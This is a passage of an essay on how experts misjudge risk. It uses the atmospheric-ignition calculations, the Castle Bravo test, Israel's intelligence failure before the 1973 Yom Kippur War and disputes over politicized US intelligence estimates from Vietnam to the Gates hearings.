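Ord thinks the physicists who checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere worked in "poor epistemic conditions", in which even able people are likely to make mistakes. Secrecy ruled out external review, so their calculation got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper does. The bomb would greatly benefit the physicists' own country, which gave them a motive to find it safe. Ord also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough.

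Bethe did check Teller's first calculation, but he belonged to the same small group and had doubted from the start that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Teller had a possible conflict of interest. Although he had raised the alarm himself, he was hoping to build a hydrogen bomb when he helped write the report showing that the atmosphere would not ignite.

Ord's complaint about who decided would stand even if the calculation were flawless. Consulting other countries in 1942 would have meant telling them about the bomb, and few people in Washington would have considered it. Oversight within the government was also loose. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves recalled that he had not told a superior about serious trouble with the gas plant's filters. He said that no one in that position should have let him go "freewheeling".

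Ord proposes two remedies that would not have required telling anyone outside the project. A red team, a separate group assigned to find faults, could have made the strongest case for stopping, including the argument that even a small remaining chance was too great. A second team of atomic scientists could have analysed the problem from scratch, to see whether it reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

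The wartime programmes provide some evidence for having a second team. British and German physicists each measured how well graphite slows neutrons, got it wrong, and gave up on graphite reactors. The Americans, who had measured it correctly, told the British that their result was wrong. The Germans never found out, and kept relying on heavy water from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord observes that the measurement was fairly easy, but that once a team had made it, nobody saw a reason to repeat it.

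Good physicists were scarce, and a second team would have taken some of them away from work on the bomb. But only three people signed the 1946 report on the atmosphere, so the loss would probably have been small.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation of risk gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full chance as

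P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all of the risk lies in the possibility that the report is wrong.

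The chance of an error in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. With 30 steps and a one in ten thousand chance of an error at each, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York needed about that many steps to put one risk below two in a billion a year. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the argument and repaired it.

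Bethe's statement that ignition was "simply impossible" makes the first half of the formula zero but does not change the second half, which covers the risk if the physicists' argument was flawed. If there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of ignition given such a flaw would have to be below 3 in 10,000 to stay within the limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

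That last probability is the weak point of the method, because there is rarely any good way to estimate it, and a pessimist can choose a number that makes anything look reckless. Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea what value to give it for modern colliders. They argue that their reasoning would not forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can describe how that might destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel. A hidden flaw might also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* has had some influence beyond philosophy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰.

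A safety judgment is more reliable when independent arguments support it. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The physicists at Los Alamos had two somewhat separate arguments that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Even if they had misjudged how readily nitrogen fuses, it would still have been hard for a bomb to heat enough air. But the same three people wrote both arguments from the same theory, so a mistake in one could easily have carried over into the other.

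Konopinski, Marvin and Teller carefully chose pessimistic values. This allows for uncertainty about the quantities in a model, but it is less help against this kind of error because it does nothing about a reaction that the model leaves out.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, and his earlier article with Hillerbrand and Sandberg gives a range of 4 to 8. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

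The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers at Los Alamos expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons also broke up lithium-7, which produced tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Ord reports that lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than lithium-6.

Ord uses the 1954 test as evidence about the earlier check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The 1954 designers had worked on their calculation for much longer and knew more about fusion, but they still made a major error. Ord argues that the wartime project should have required less than a 1% chance of such an error before risking the atmosphere, and he is not sure it met that standard. One mistake cannot establish an error rate, but it makes it harder to believe that such errors were extremely rare.

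The comparison is imperfect because the 1946 report assessed the worst case, while the Bravo team was predicting what would happen. Ord points out elsewhere that scientists use "conservative" in two conflicting senses, either expecting nothing dramatic or preparing for the worst. Assuming that lithium-7 would add nothing to the yield is conservative for a designer who fears a dud, but it is the least cautious assumption for people downwind.

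An error of Bravo's size would not have made the air burn, because even 15 megatons is about 1/1,500 of the energy needed, by the 1946 report's estimate, to heat the smallest dangerous region. The report's safety factor of 1.6 left a much smaller margin. If fusion had released energy three times as fast as the physicists assumed in their worst case, the factor would have fallen to about 0.5, and the hot air would have gained energy faster than it lost it.

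Secrecy limited who could catch the mistake about lithium-7. A university physicist could not have questioned the assumption without knowing what was in the bomb. Ord and colleagues do not blame secrecy for the mistake itself, and scientists working in the open have made many similar ones.

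## Israel's surprise in October 1973

In the autumn of 1973, Israeli intelligence had nearly all the facts it needed, unlike the designers of Castle Bravo, who lacked a fact about lithium that nobody had measured. It had a spy close to the president of Egypt, a personal warning from the king of Jordan, and reports of two armies massing on Israel's borders. Yet until a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, it officially judged war unlikely. The attack came at 2 p.m. on 6 October, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel won the war in under three weeks, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

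Israel depended on warning more than most countries do. About three quarters of its army were reservists with civilian jobs, who needed at least a day to mobilize, and its defence plans assumed two days' notice. Without the reservists, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, the regular army had 177 tanks against 1,400 Syrian ones on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967, and 450 soldiers in 16 small forts against five Egyptian infantry divisions along the Suez Canal. Military Intelligence, a branch of the army, was responsible for giving warning. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran spies but had no authority to challenge the army's assessments.

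### The Concept and the agent behind it

Israelis later called the assumption that misled them "the Concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, described it as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. This implied that Israel had little to fear from Syria either while Egypt lacked the aircraft, so a mistake about Egypt would lead analysts to discount warnings from both fronts.

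The first part came largely from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan offered his services to the Mossad in London in about 1969 and supplied top-level Egyptian documents, including war plans. He reported that Sadat wanted long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields, and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv so that Israel would not bomb Cairo. Both had to come from the Soviet Union. Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, calls this "an intelligence gem" and argues that the analysts only had to watch for the deliveries.

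During 1972, however, Sadat settled on a smaller war in which his army would cross the canal, hold a strip of the Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and seek the rest through diplomacy. That plan did not require the bombers, so the Concept now described a strategy Sadat had dropped. Analysts kept counting aircraft. They also argued about the Scuds and decided that Egypt could not yet use them. Oren says they were wrong, although Marwan reported on the eve of the war that Egypt's new ground-to-ground missiles were not operational.

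### The warnings, April to October

Meron Medzini, who was the Israeli government's press chief in 1973, recalls in an essay for the Indian institute MEI that King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel of war at the end of April that year and again on 9 May. The army went on an expensive alert. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, thought war very unlikely, and he looked right when none came. But Medzini writes that Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, put off the attack partly because of the alert. If so, the warnings were sound and only looked like a false alarm because Israel had acted on them.

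On 25 September, Hussein flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to meet Prime Minister Golda Meir. He told her that a very sensitive source had reported the Syrian army in "pre-jump positions", and that he thought Egypt would join in. He gave no date. Meir telephoned the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, who soon sent a second armoured brigade to the Golan, doubling the number of tanks there. Brookings credits this reinforcement with saving the front.

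Zeira and Aryeh Shalev, his head of research, thought the king was guessing. Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk, had listened to the meeting through earphones and told Shalev that it meant war with both countries. Shalev called him an alarmist. Keniezer also told the head of the Syrian desk, who did not normally see information from the king. So the officer responsible for judging Syria's intentions was not supposed to hear one of the best reports about them. No one told the intelligence officer of Northern Command, whose troops faced the Syrians.

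Egypt began a large exercise along the canal on 1 October. Egyptian troops had massed there in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and Zeira later told the commission he had not been alarmed because an officer who sees this "for the fourth time" takes it for a drill. Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes his testimony. Analysts read the Syrian build-up as defensive. They had some grounds for this, since Israeli fighters had shot down 11 Syrian jets on 13 September and Syria had some reason to expect further clashes.

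Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior officer, tracked Egyptian units for Southern Command. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, on 1 and 3 October he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers that pointed to Egyptian preparations for war. Gedalia agreed with headquarters that war was unlikely and did not forward the papers. Secrecy rules did not prevent him from doing so, because he was entitled to pass Siman-Tov's work to Military Intelligence.

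On the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Zeira admitted that this was the most serious sign so far and that he had no good explanation, but he still did not expect an attack. The same night, Marwan's handler in London sent the Mossad an urgent telegram warning of war. According to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal failures of Yom Kippur War*, the Mossad aide who received it told the commission, "We had never had a telegram like that." Lappin's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* lists the failure to pass on the telegram among the serious shortcomings of those days.

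By Friday 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria apparently thought war was certain or highly likely. Their department's assessment that day described the preparations in detail and then concluded, in its fortieth paragraph, that the probability of an attack was low. Readers could not tell that most of the specialists disagreed with the conclusion. Zeira told the General Staff that the odds were "lower than low", according to the transcript Gross quotes in *'Odds of war lower than low'*. The government put the regular army on full alert but did not call up the reserves.

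Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, met Marwan in London that night. According to the resulting message, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Egypt and Syria would attack together on Saturday "towards evening", and the Egyptians would cross the canal on bridges and advance about 10 kilometres. Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99%, since Sadat might change his mind at the last minute. He also reported that the Egyptians were puzzled by Israel's lack of response, and he suggested that Israel might prevent the war by broadcasting the plan.

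Meir's military secretary woke her shortly before 4 a.m. *From Groupthink to Polythink in the Yom Kippur Decisions of 1973* (Mintz and Schneiderman, 2017) draws on transcripts of the morning's meetings. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, wanted to strike first and call up 200,000 reservists. Dayan opposed a first strike and proposed mobilizing 50,000 to 60,000 men, because he feared that the world would call Israel the aggressor. Zeira said that Sadat would probably back down. By 9:20, Meir had rejected the strike and accepted a call-up of 100,000 to 120,000. The army expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m.

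Zeira also reassured Dayan's meeting that the Americans saw no sign of war. But US analysts had relied heavily on Israel's assessment, so their view was not independent confirmation of his department's. The State Department's intelligence chief, Ray Cline, later complained that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves", a remark that the National Security Archive, an American research group, found in declassified files.

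### The listening system that was switched off

Israel also had a secret listening system inside Egypt, which officials called the "special means of collection". Its details remain classified. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* repeats an American journalist's description of battery-powered devices on telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. Operators could switch them on remotely and hear calls, as well as conversations in the rooms with the telephones.

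In 1972 the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, relying on this system, promised Meir a timely warning. In May 1973 it helped show that an Egyptian exercise was only an exercise, and leaders came to expect at least 48 hours' notice from it. The few who knew of it called it Israel's insurance policy. That summer the Egyptians apparently found some other Israeli equipment. From June, operators switched the system on only for brief tests every few weeks. Only Zeira could authorize its use.

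Menachem Digli, who headed intelligence collection, told the commission that in the week before the war he asked Zeira two or three times a day to switch on the devices. Digli did not expect war either, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to use everything they had. Zeira refused because he saw no need and feared that the Egyptians would find the devices.

Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* quotes Zeira's testimony about the devices: "My criterion for turning them on was a situation of uncertainty." Apart from two short periods, he had felt no uncertainty. Yet he also told the commission that these sources were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a system he would use only when he doubted the assessment could not protect against an assessment he was wrongly sure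 of.

Zeira's superiors thought the system was running. Dayan told the commission that he had been certain it was, and that this was largely why he believed Egypt could not surprise Israel. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, said he too had been "completely certain" it was running. Elazar testified that he learned the truth only after the war. Two officers said Elazar had told them that he asked Zeira whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira said yes. On the Friday morning, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered that it was "totally quiet".

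Dayan and Elazar both had good reason to say that someone had misled them. Zeira denied that his answer to Dayan referred to the special means, but he did not claim to have told his superiors that the system was off. He defended his silence by saying that he did not usually "pass the buck" upwards and that it was not his responsibility whether the prime minister and defence minister knew. One commissioner replied that this was "a matter of life and death".

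A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the misunderstanding could matter. Suppose Dayan thought there was a 20% chance of war, and believed that the system would detect preparations nine times in ten and never give a false alarm. Out of 100 such weeks, 20 would lead to war, and the system would be silent in two of those and in all 80 peaceful weeks. Silence would then lower the chance of war to 2 in 82, or about 2%. If the system was off, its silence was not evidence of peace, and the chance was still 20%.

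Accounts differ on when the system was on. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated it, says Zeira allowed only a technical check on the night of 4 October, which ended early on Friday. Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document proving it ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m., and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports him, citing a telegram that lists the lines covered. If they are right, "totally quiet" accurately described one night, but it was not evidence about the three days before, when the devices had been off and Digli was asking to use them.

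It is also uncertain whether the system would have given a warning. Uri Naaman, an intelligence officer from the period, says that once it was fully on, it confirmed preparations for war. Zeira said it gave no sign until the war began. Another officer, Noam Shapira, thinks it would have added nothing to what Israel already knew. Egyptian secrecy was tight. At least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know on 4 October that they were about to attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Kipnis says that the final orders went out on paper in envelopes. But even a useless system could have done harm, because leaders treated the lack of a warning from it as information.

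### Whom the Agranat Commission blamed

The government appointed the commission in November 1973. Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, served with another judge, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of staff. Their interim report of April 1974 gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Military Intelligence had clung to the Concept after it became obsolete. Zeira had no grounds for his absolute promise to give the army enough warning to call up the reserves. His department had explained away an unprecedented build-up as a Syrian defensive deployment and an Egyptian exercise.

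The commission found that commanders relied on the promise of warning, and so had no detailed plan for the regular army to hold both fronts alone if the intelligence assessment was wrong and an attack came by surprise.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev, two other intelligence officers and the general in charge of Southern Command. It also recommended dismissing Elazar, who in its view should have asked for a partial call-up at the start of the week and a large one by Friday morning. It did not blame Dayan or Meir. It considered only ministers' direct responsibility, and decided that a reasonable defence minister did not have to order precautions beyond those his generals recommended.

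This was hard on Elazar, who later told the commander of the signals intelligence unit that he had taken silence from the listening system as a sign that all was well. The published extracts of the report mention only that Zeira failed to take "additional measures that were at his disposal", which presumably refers to that system. Much of the testimony about it stayed secret for about 40 years, so Israelis judging Elazar in 1974 could not consider his best defence.

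The commission praised Meir for deciding quickly on "the full mobilization of the reserves", but the transcripts that Mintz and Schneiderman used show that the compromise was little more than half of what Elazar had first requested. The public was less forgiving, and Meir resigned within two weeks of the report.

### The dispute over blame

Many scholars attribute the surprise to groupthink, in which social pressure, a dominant leader and self-censorship push a group towards one view. Mintz and Schneiderman accept this explanation for the period up to the evening of 5 October, after which the leaders plainly disagreed. Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of collection, remembered that people felt free to speak in meetings under Shalev, and that no one raised a hand when asked whether they disagreed. But Keniezer and Siman-Tov did disagree, as did the intelligence chiefs of the navy and Northern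 Command. The people who thought alike were at the top, and they either overruled the dissenters or never heard from them.

Uri Bar-Joseph, the Israeli historian who has written most about the surprise, puts far more weight on Zeira. Aderet (2023), in *The Historian Who Says Israel Didn't Screw Up the Yom Kippur War*, quotes him as calling it "an individual failure by the Military Intelligence chief". In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Bar-Joseph argues that confusion over the listening system is the missing explanation for why Israel knew so much yet failed to mobilize. He believes Zeira knew that his superiors were mistaken about the system and deliberately did not correct them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) reports that a psychological study found Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity, though Bar-Joseph doubts that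 anyone will fully explain Zeira's conduct.

The evidence is strong that Zeira left his superiors with a false belief, but it is less clear that he caused the surprise alone. He had been in the job only a year, and the commission noted that he inherited the Concept. Shalev had run research since 1967, and Gedalia did not need Zeira's permission to forward two memoranda.

Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, blames the politicians. He considers the Agranat Commission biased in favour of Meir and Dayan, and notes that one member, Yigael Yadin, wanted a seat in Meir's cabinet. In Oren's account, the most important belief was that the regular army could stop any invasion by itself. He argues that by Friday the leaders suspected war might be close, despite what Military Intelligence told them, but with an election three weeks away, they judged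 that mobilizing would be worse than waiting.

The Saturday transcripts support part of this. Even with an explicit warning, Dayan wanted only a limited call-up, for diplomatic reasons. That suggests an earlier warning might not have produced the full mobilization that the commission thought necessary. But the low estimate of the likelihood of war and the supposed silence of the special means also made waiting seem low-risk, so the intelligence influenced the politicians' choice.

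In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Adam Raz agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled Elazar, but argues that Dayan knew. He thinks Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to attack first so that Israel could stop them and settle on a new defensive line, and that Zeira was serving that policy. If Raz is right, the apparent intelligence failure was a concealed political decision. His argument requires Dayan to have lied to the commission about a central fact, and it rests largely on inferring Dayan's motives from his policies.

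Egyptian deception also contributed. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes planted newspaper stories about neglected Soviet equipment and Syrian tanks dug in as if for defence. Shlaim accuses the Agranat Commission of hindsight because it focused on the signals that proved right and paid too little attention to the many that pointed the other way.

Sources disagree on whether Marwan was part of the deception. In September 2025 the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation, based on unpublished intelligence files, that called him the deception's "spearhead". Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report* summarizes the investigation as finding that Marwan took part from late August in the meetings that set the date of the war, but gave Israel false dates and assurances that war would not come. Shlomo Gazit, who took over Military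 Intelligence after the war, had reached the same conclusion in remarks released after his death. The Mossad called the findings baseless. Bar-Joseph had earlier argued in *A Question of Loyalty* that Marwan was a genuine spy.

Marwan's last message counts against the deception theory because it laid out the Egyptian plan in detail and suggested a way to stop the attack, a strange risk for an agent trying to protect the plan. However, the message came too late for an orderly mobilization and gave the wrong hour. Even if Marwan never lied, the Concept could have misled Israel if it rested on an accurate report of what Sadat wanted in 1971 and nobody asked whether he still wanted it.

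Fixed belief is the best-supported explanation for the main error, because it explains why even officers who had the reports misread both armies. Compartmentalization kept Hussein's warning from people who could have used it. It mattered most with the special means, because so few people could discuss the system that no one corrected Dayan and Elazar. Deference helped keep dissent from reaching them. There is no good evidence that Meir or Dayan ordered anyone to change an assessment. Shlaim nevertheless thought political leaders had dominated intelligence too much, and the Concept suited a government that felt little urgency about giving up territory.

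### Several assessors and a devil's advocate

The commission mainly sought to end Military Intelligence's monopoly. It proposed a research unit in the Mossad, a stronger and more independent one in the Foreign Ministry, and an intelligence adviser with a small staff to help the prime minister compare their views. It also wanted clear rules on who received raw reports, and more opportunity for dissenting analysts in Military Intelligence to have their views sent outside it. With that last change, ministers could have learned on 5 October how many specialists expected war.

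Gazit also set up a review department to act as a devil's advocate. Israelis know it as Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite is reasonable" in Aramaic. Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the head of Military Intelligence, so the analysts it criticizes cannot block its papers, although the department is still part of the same organization.

Oren thinks it was sensible to stop depending on one source of assessments, but doubts that having more would have changed much in 1973. Ministers who were sure the army could absorb an attack might have read three dissenting papers and still waited. A rival analyst in the Mossad or a devil's advocate would also probably have taken the silence of the special means as seriously as Dayan did. Someone other than Zeira needed the right to ask the operators whether the system was on, and to tell the ministers the answer.

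The government only partly carried out the reforms. Roll writes in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* that Military Intelligence still leads the national assessment and that no body combines the agencies' analysis. He blames institutional resistance and politicians who lacked the resolve to overcome it. The devil's advocate unit was still operating in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel.

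## How overt and subtle politicization came to be told apart, 1967 to 1992

After 1973, Israel's reformers wanted the prime minister to hear from more than one agency. Americans had been arguing since the 1940s about the related question of how close analysts should be to the leaders they advise. Disputes in 1967, 1976 and 1991 showed that how leaders exert pressure matters at least as much as how close they are to analysts. In 1967, military officers were under orders to keep a number low. In 1991, analysts complained of slanting that nobody had ordered, and the man they accused replied that no slanting could be found.

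### The quarrel over distance

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had run wartime research for the US government, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in 1949. He wanted analysts to work in a separate organization from policymakers but keep asking policymakers what they needed to know. According to Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought good administration could ease most of the problems of working directly for policy officials, such as bosses who wasted analysts' time on trivial questions. But he saw no way to stop analysts from skewing their work to fit the boss's wishes and fears. He conceded that being too far from policymakers was the greater danger, because intelligence that nobody used was useless.

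Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who also taught at Yale, attacked the book in a review, complaining that intelligence officers treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and thought their job was to read it out. Kendall wanted to know what would decide whether General de Gaulle took power in France, and which of those factors outsiders could influence, rather than be told that de Gaulle would take power in six months. Analysts could do this only if they understood what their leaders were trying to achieve, including at home.

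From 1952 to 1967, Kent ran the CIA office that wrote National Intelligence Estimates, and he became warier of policymakers. He warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would "begin to serve power rather than truth". In the early 1960s the CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia, which made the trip downtown longer. By 1967, analysts should have been fairly safe from political pressure if distance protected them.

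### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In May 1967 the US military command in Saigon, known as MACV, put enemy strength in South Vietnam at 292,000. That total depended on who counted as an enemy. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1984), the former CIA analyst Sam Adams describes working on this question. MACV's list included guerrillas and part-time village defenders as well as regular soldiers, but MACV had done little research on the irregulars since 1962. After visiting Vietnam and reading stacks of raw reports, Adams estimated the total at 600,000. Several of his colleagues thought it was about 500,000.

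Harold Ford's history for the CIA, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, quotes the cables that followed. In August, General Creighton Abrams, MACV's deputy commander, wrote that counting the self-defence forces would produce a total of 420,000 to 431,000, when the press had been given a figure of about 299,000. He wanted the coming estimate to leave those forces out. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher total. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's count, told George Allen of the CIA that he believed the figure of 500,000, but that his command would not let him go above 300,000.

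Richard Helms, the CIA director, had told the agencies to settle on a number. In September he sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon with a team that included Adams. Carver cabled on 10 September that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", but four days later he gave in. The agreed text outraged Adams. It put enemy forces at 249,000, listed 85,000 political workers separately, and gave no number for the self-defence forces.

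Ford could not establish exactly why Carver changed his mind. MACV had some respectable arguments, since part-time fighters were hard to define and the evidence about them was thin. Carver's own team was divided, and the US commander and the US ambassador both opposed him. MACV's officers had been ordered to defend their command's count, but there is no sign that anyone ordered Carver to accept it. Helms had asked him to reach an agreement, however, and because MACV's officers were not allowed to compromise, any agreement had to be close to their number.

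The same month, Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments in the war. Carver's office refused, but another part of the agency wrote the list. Helms attached a note saying it was not a true picture of the war. Rostow took the note off and gave the list to the president. Allen recalled that Rostow also asked him more than once whose side he was on and why he didn't "join the team".

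In January 1968 the enemy attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, and local and irregular forces played a large part. Their role is hard to reconcile with MACV's claim that such forces had little military value, though it does not prove that the total was 500,000. Daniel Graham, the colonel who had defended the lower count in Saigon, later told Allen that "of course" he had not believed it.

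### Team B

In 1976 the pressure was to raise the estimate of the threat. A presidential advisory board thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet nuclear forces, with some reason, since the agencies had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence and write a rival assessment. The panel now generally known as Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win such a war.

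Giving the evidence to a second group is a sensible way to test an assessment, and the point about analysts' assumptions was worth making. But Team B's report acknowledged that its members had been selected for their more sombre view of the Soviet threat, and no matching panel of doves reviewed the same files. Team B forecast that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984; the actual number was less than half that. When Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret.

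Rovner includes the affair among his cases of politicization. President Gerald Ford was competing for the Republican nomination against Ronald Reagan, who accused him of weakness towards Moscow. The choice of critics had largely determined what they would say, so nobody had to order CIA analysts to change their wording.

### The Gates hearings

Robert Gates took charge of the CIA's analysis in January 1982, under William Casey, a director with strong views about the Soviet Union. Gates wanted intelligence officers "down in the trenches with the policymakers", a position closer to Kendall's than to Kent's later view. He told his new staff that too much of their work was irrelevant, late or "just flat wrong", and that all draft assessments would now come to him before publication. Davis, who taught a course for CIA analysts, remembers students invoking Kent's name to resist Gates.

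When President Bush nominated Gates to run the agency in 1991, several former colleagues testified against him, including Melvin Goodman and Jennifer Glaudemans, who had both worked in the office that studied the Soviet Union, and Harold Ford, who later wrote the Vietnam history. Gates answered twenty allegations one by one in testimony printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates* (1992).

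One dispute concerned a 1985 estimate on Iran. Glaudemans later wrote in *Has Gates learned his lesson?* (Los Angeles Times) that the draft had reversed her office's contribution. Gates testified that the officer in charge had shown him the Soviet office's text alongside a rewrite, and that he had preferred the rewrite. The officer then put the rewrite into the draft and, without Gates's knowledge, cited his agreement with it. The officer denied telling anyone that the debate was closed. The unhappy analysts did not complain to Gates or to their own office director. If this account is right, Gates only gave an opinion on a draft, but hearing about it could still have discouraged analysts from objecting.

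Gates was also accused of slanting a 1985 paper on the attempt to kill Pope John Paul II. The paper made the case for Soviet involvement without considering the case against it. A note warning of this had been removed, and the project manager said he had removed it himself. Gates said he had told the manager that Casey was convinced of Soviet guilt, but that he himself was agnostic and expected the manager to be too. In Gates's favour, several participants remembered him asking for a section on the weaknesses in the evidence, though the manager still knew what answer Casey expected.

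Gates said he used to ask analysts whether anyone had distorted their work. They almost always said no, but had heard that it happened in the next branch. When he went there, he got the same answer. The agency's inspector general had also found that some analysts, especially junior ones, believed politicization was happening but could not give concrete examples. Gates thought people were mistaking tough editing for political pressure. Douglas MacEachin, who had run the Soviet office, said one of its divisions treated every request to consider a competing view as political.

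The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* lists findings from those years that must have been unwelcome to the administration, such as a judgment that Soviet military spending was levelling off. These findings make it unlikely that Gates and Casey slanted everything. They are weaker evidence about the topics Casey cared about most, and Gates noted that most of the complaints concerned one fairly narrow area, Soviet policy in the Third World. The Senate confirmed Gates by 64 to 31. In the U.S. Senate's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates, of Virginia* (1991), one supporter said that the committee had found "no smoking gun".

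### The 1992 speech and the ombudsman

Gates accepted during the hearings that the perception of politicization was real and that analysts might censor themselves because of it. In March 1992 he told CIA staff that even the perception of a tainted search for truth "deeply troubles us" (Gates, 1992, *Guarding Against Politicization*). A task force he had set up had surveyed the analysts, and more than half said that papers were forced to fit a view "thought to be held" by a more senior manager often enough to be a concern, which can happen even when the senior manager has said nothing.

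According to the CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), Gates distinguished real from perceived politicization in the speech. He reminded analysts that a finished paper was the agency's judgment, not its author's. He also announced an ombudsman with access to the director, so that analysts could take complaints outside their own chain of command. But the ombudsman still worked for the CIA, and analysts had to notice a problem before they could complain about it.

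### Direct and indirect pressure

Rovner calls overt politicization "direct" and subtle politicization "indirect". The direct form includes rewards for analysts who comply as well as threats against those who don't, and the indirect form works through tacit signals about the answer leaders would like.

Rovner tests several explanations of when leaders politicize intelligence. Intelligence chiefs might be too friendly with leaders, or agencies might be too involved in making policy or depend on leaders for money and prestige. He finds domestic politics more convincing than any of these. President Johnson's administration at first ignored the CIA's views on Vietnam. It tried to change them only after Johnson had publicly committed himself to a war that was losing support, though the CIA had moved no closer to the White House in the meantime.

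Subtle pressure can work through ordinary office routines, such as asking the same question repeatedly. In his FPRI piece, Rovner describes officials doing this before the Iraq war, until some analysts suspected them of fishing for a particular answer. Even if each question is reasonable, analysts who spend weeks searching for evidence of one thing have less time to look for evidence against it.

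Managers can also examine unwelcome drafts more closely than welcome ones. If a manager sends back every reassuring paper for more proof and lets the alarming ones through, most of the errors that survive will overstate the threat, even if every correction is sound. Repeated negative reactions can also lead analysts to alter later reports to avoid more of the same. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal counts this as politicization, according to a summary of his categories in War on the Rocks.

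Promotion gives analysts a more personal reason to go along. Allen recalled that in the early 1960s military analysts had to write "Headway Reports" on Vietnam that contained only signs of progress, and they understood that their careers depended on it. Rovner also cites historians who argue that the US Air Force rewarded analysts for high estimates of Soviet forces, which helped justify buying more missiles and bombers.

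The last routine is dropping caveats. When Rostow removed Helms's note, he left the analysis unchanged, but the president did not get the warning that it was one-sided.

### Why asking analysts misses most of it

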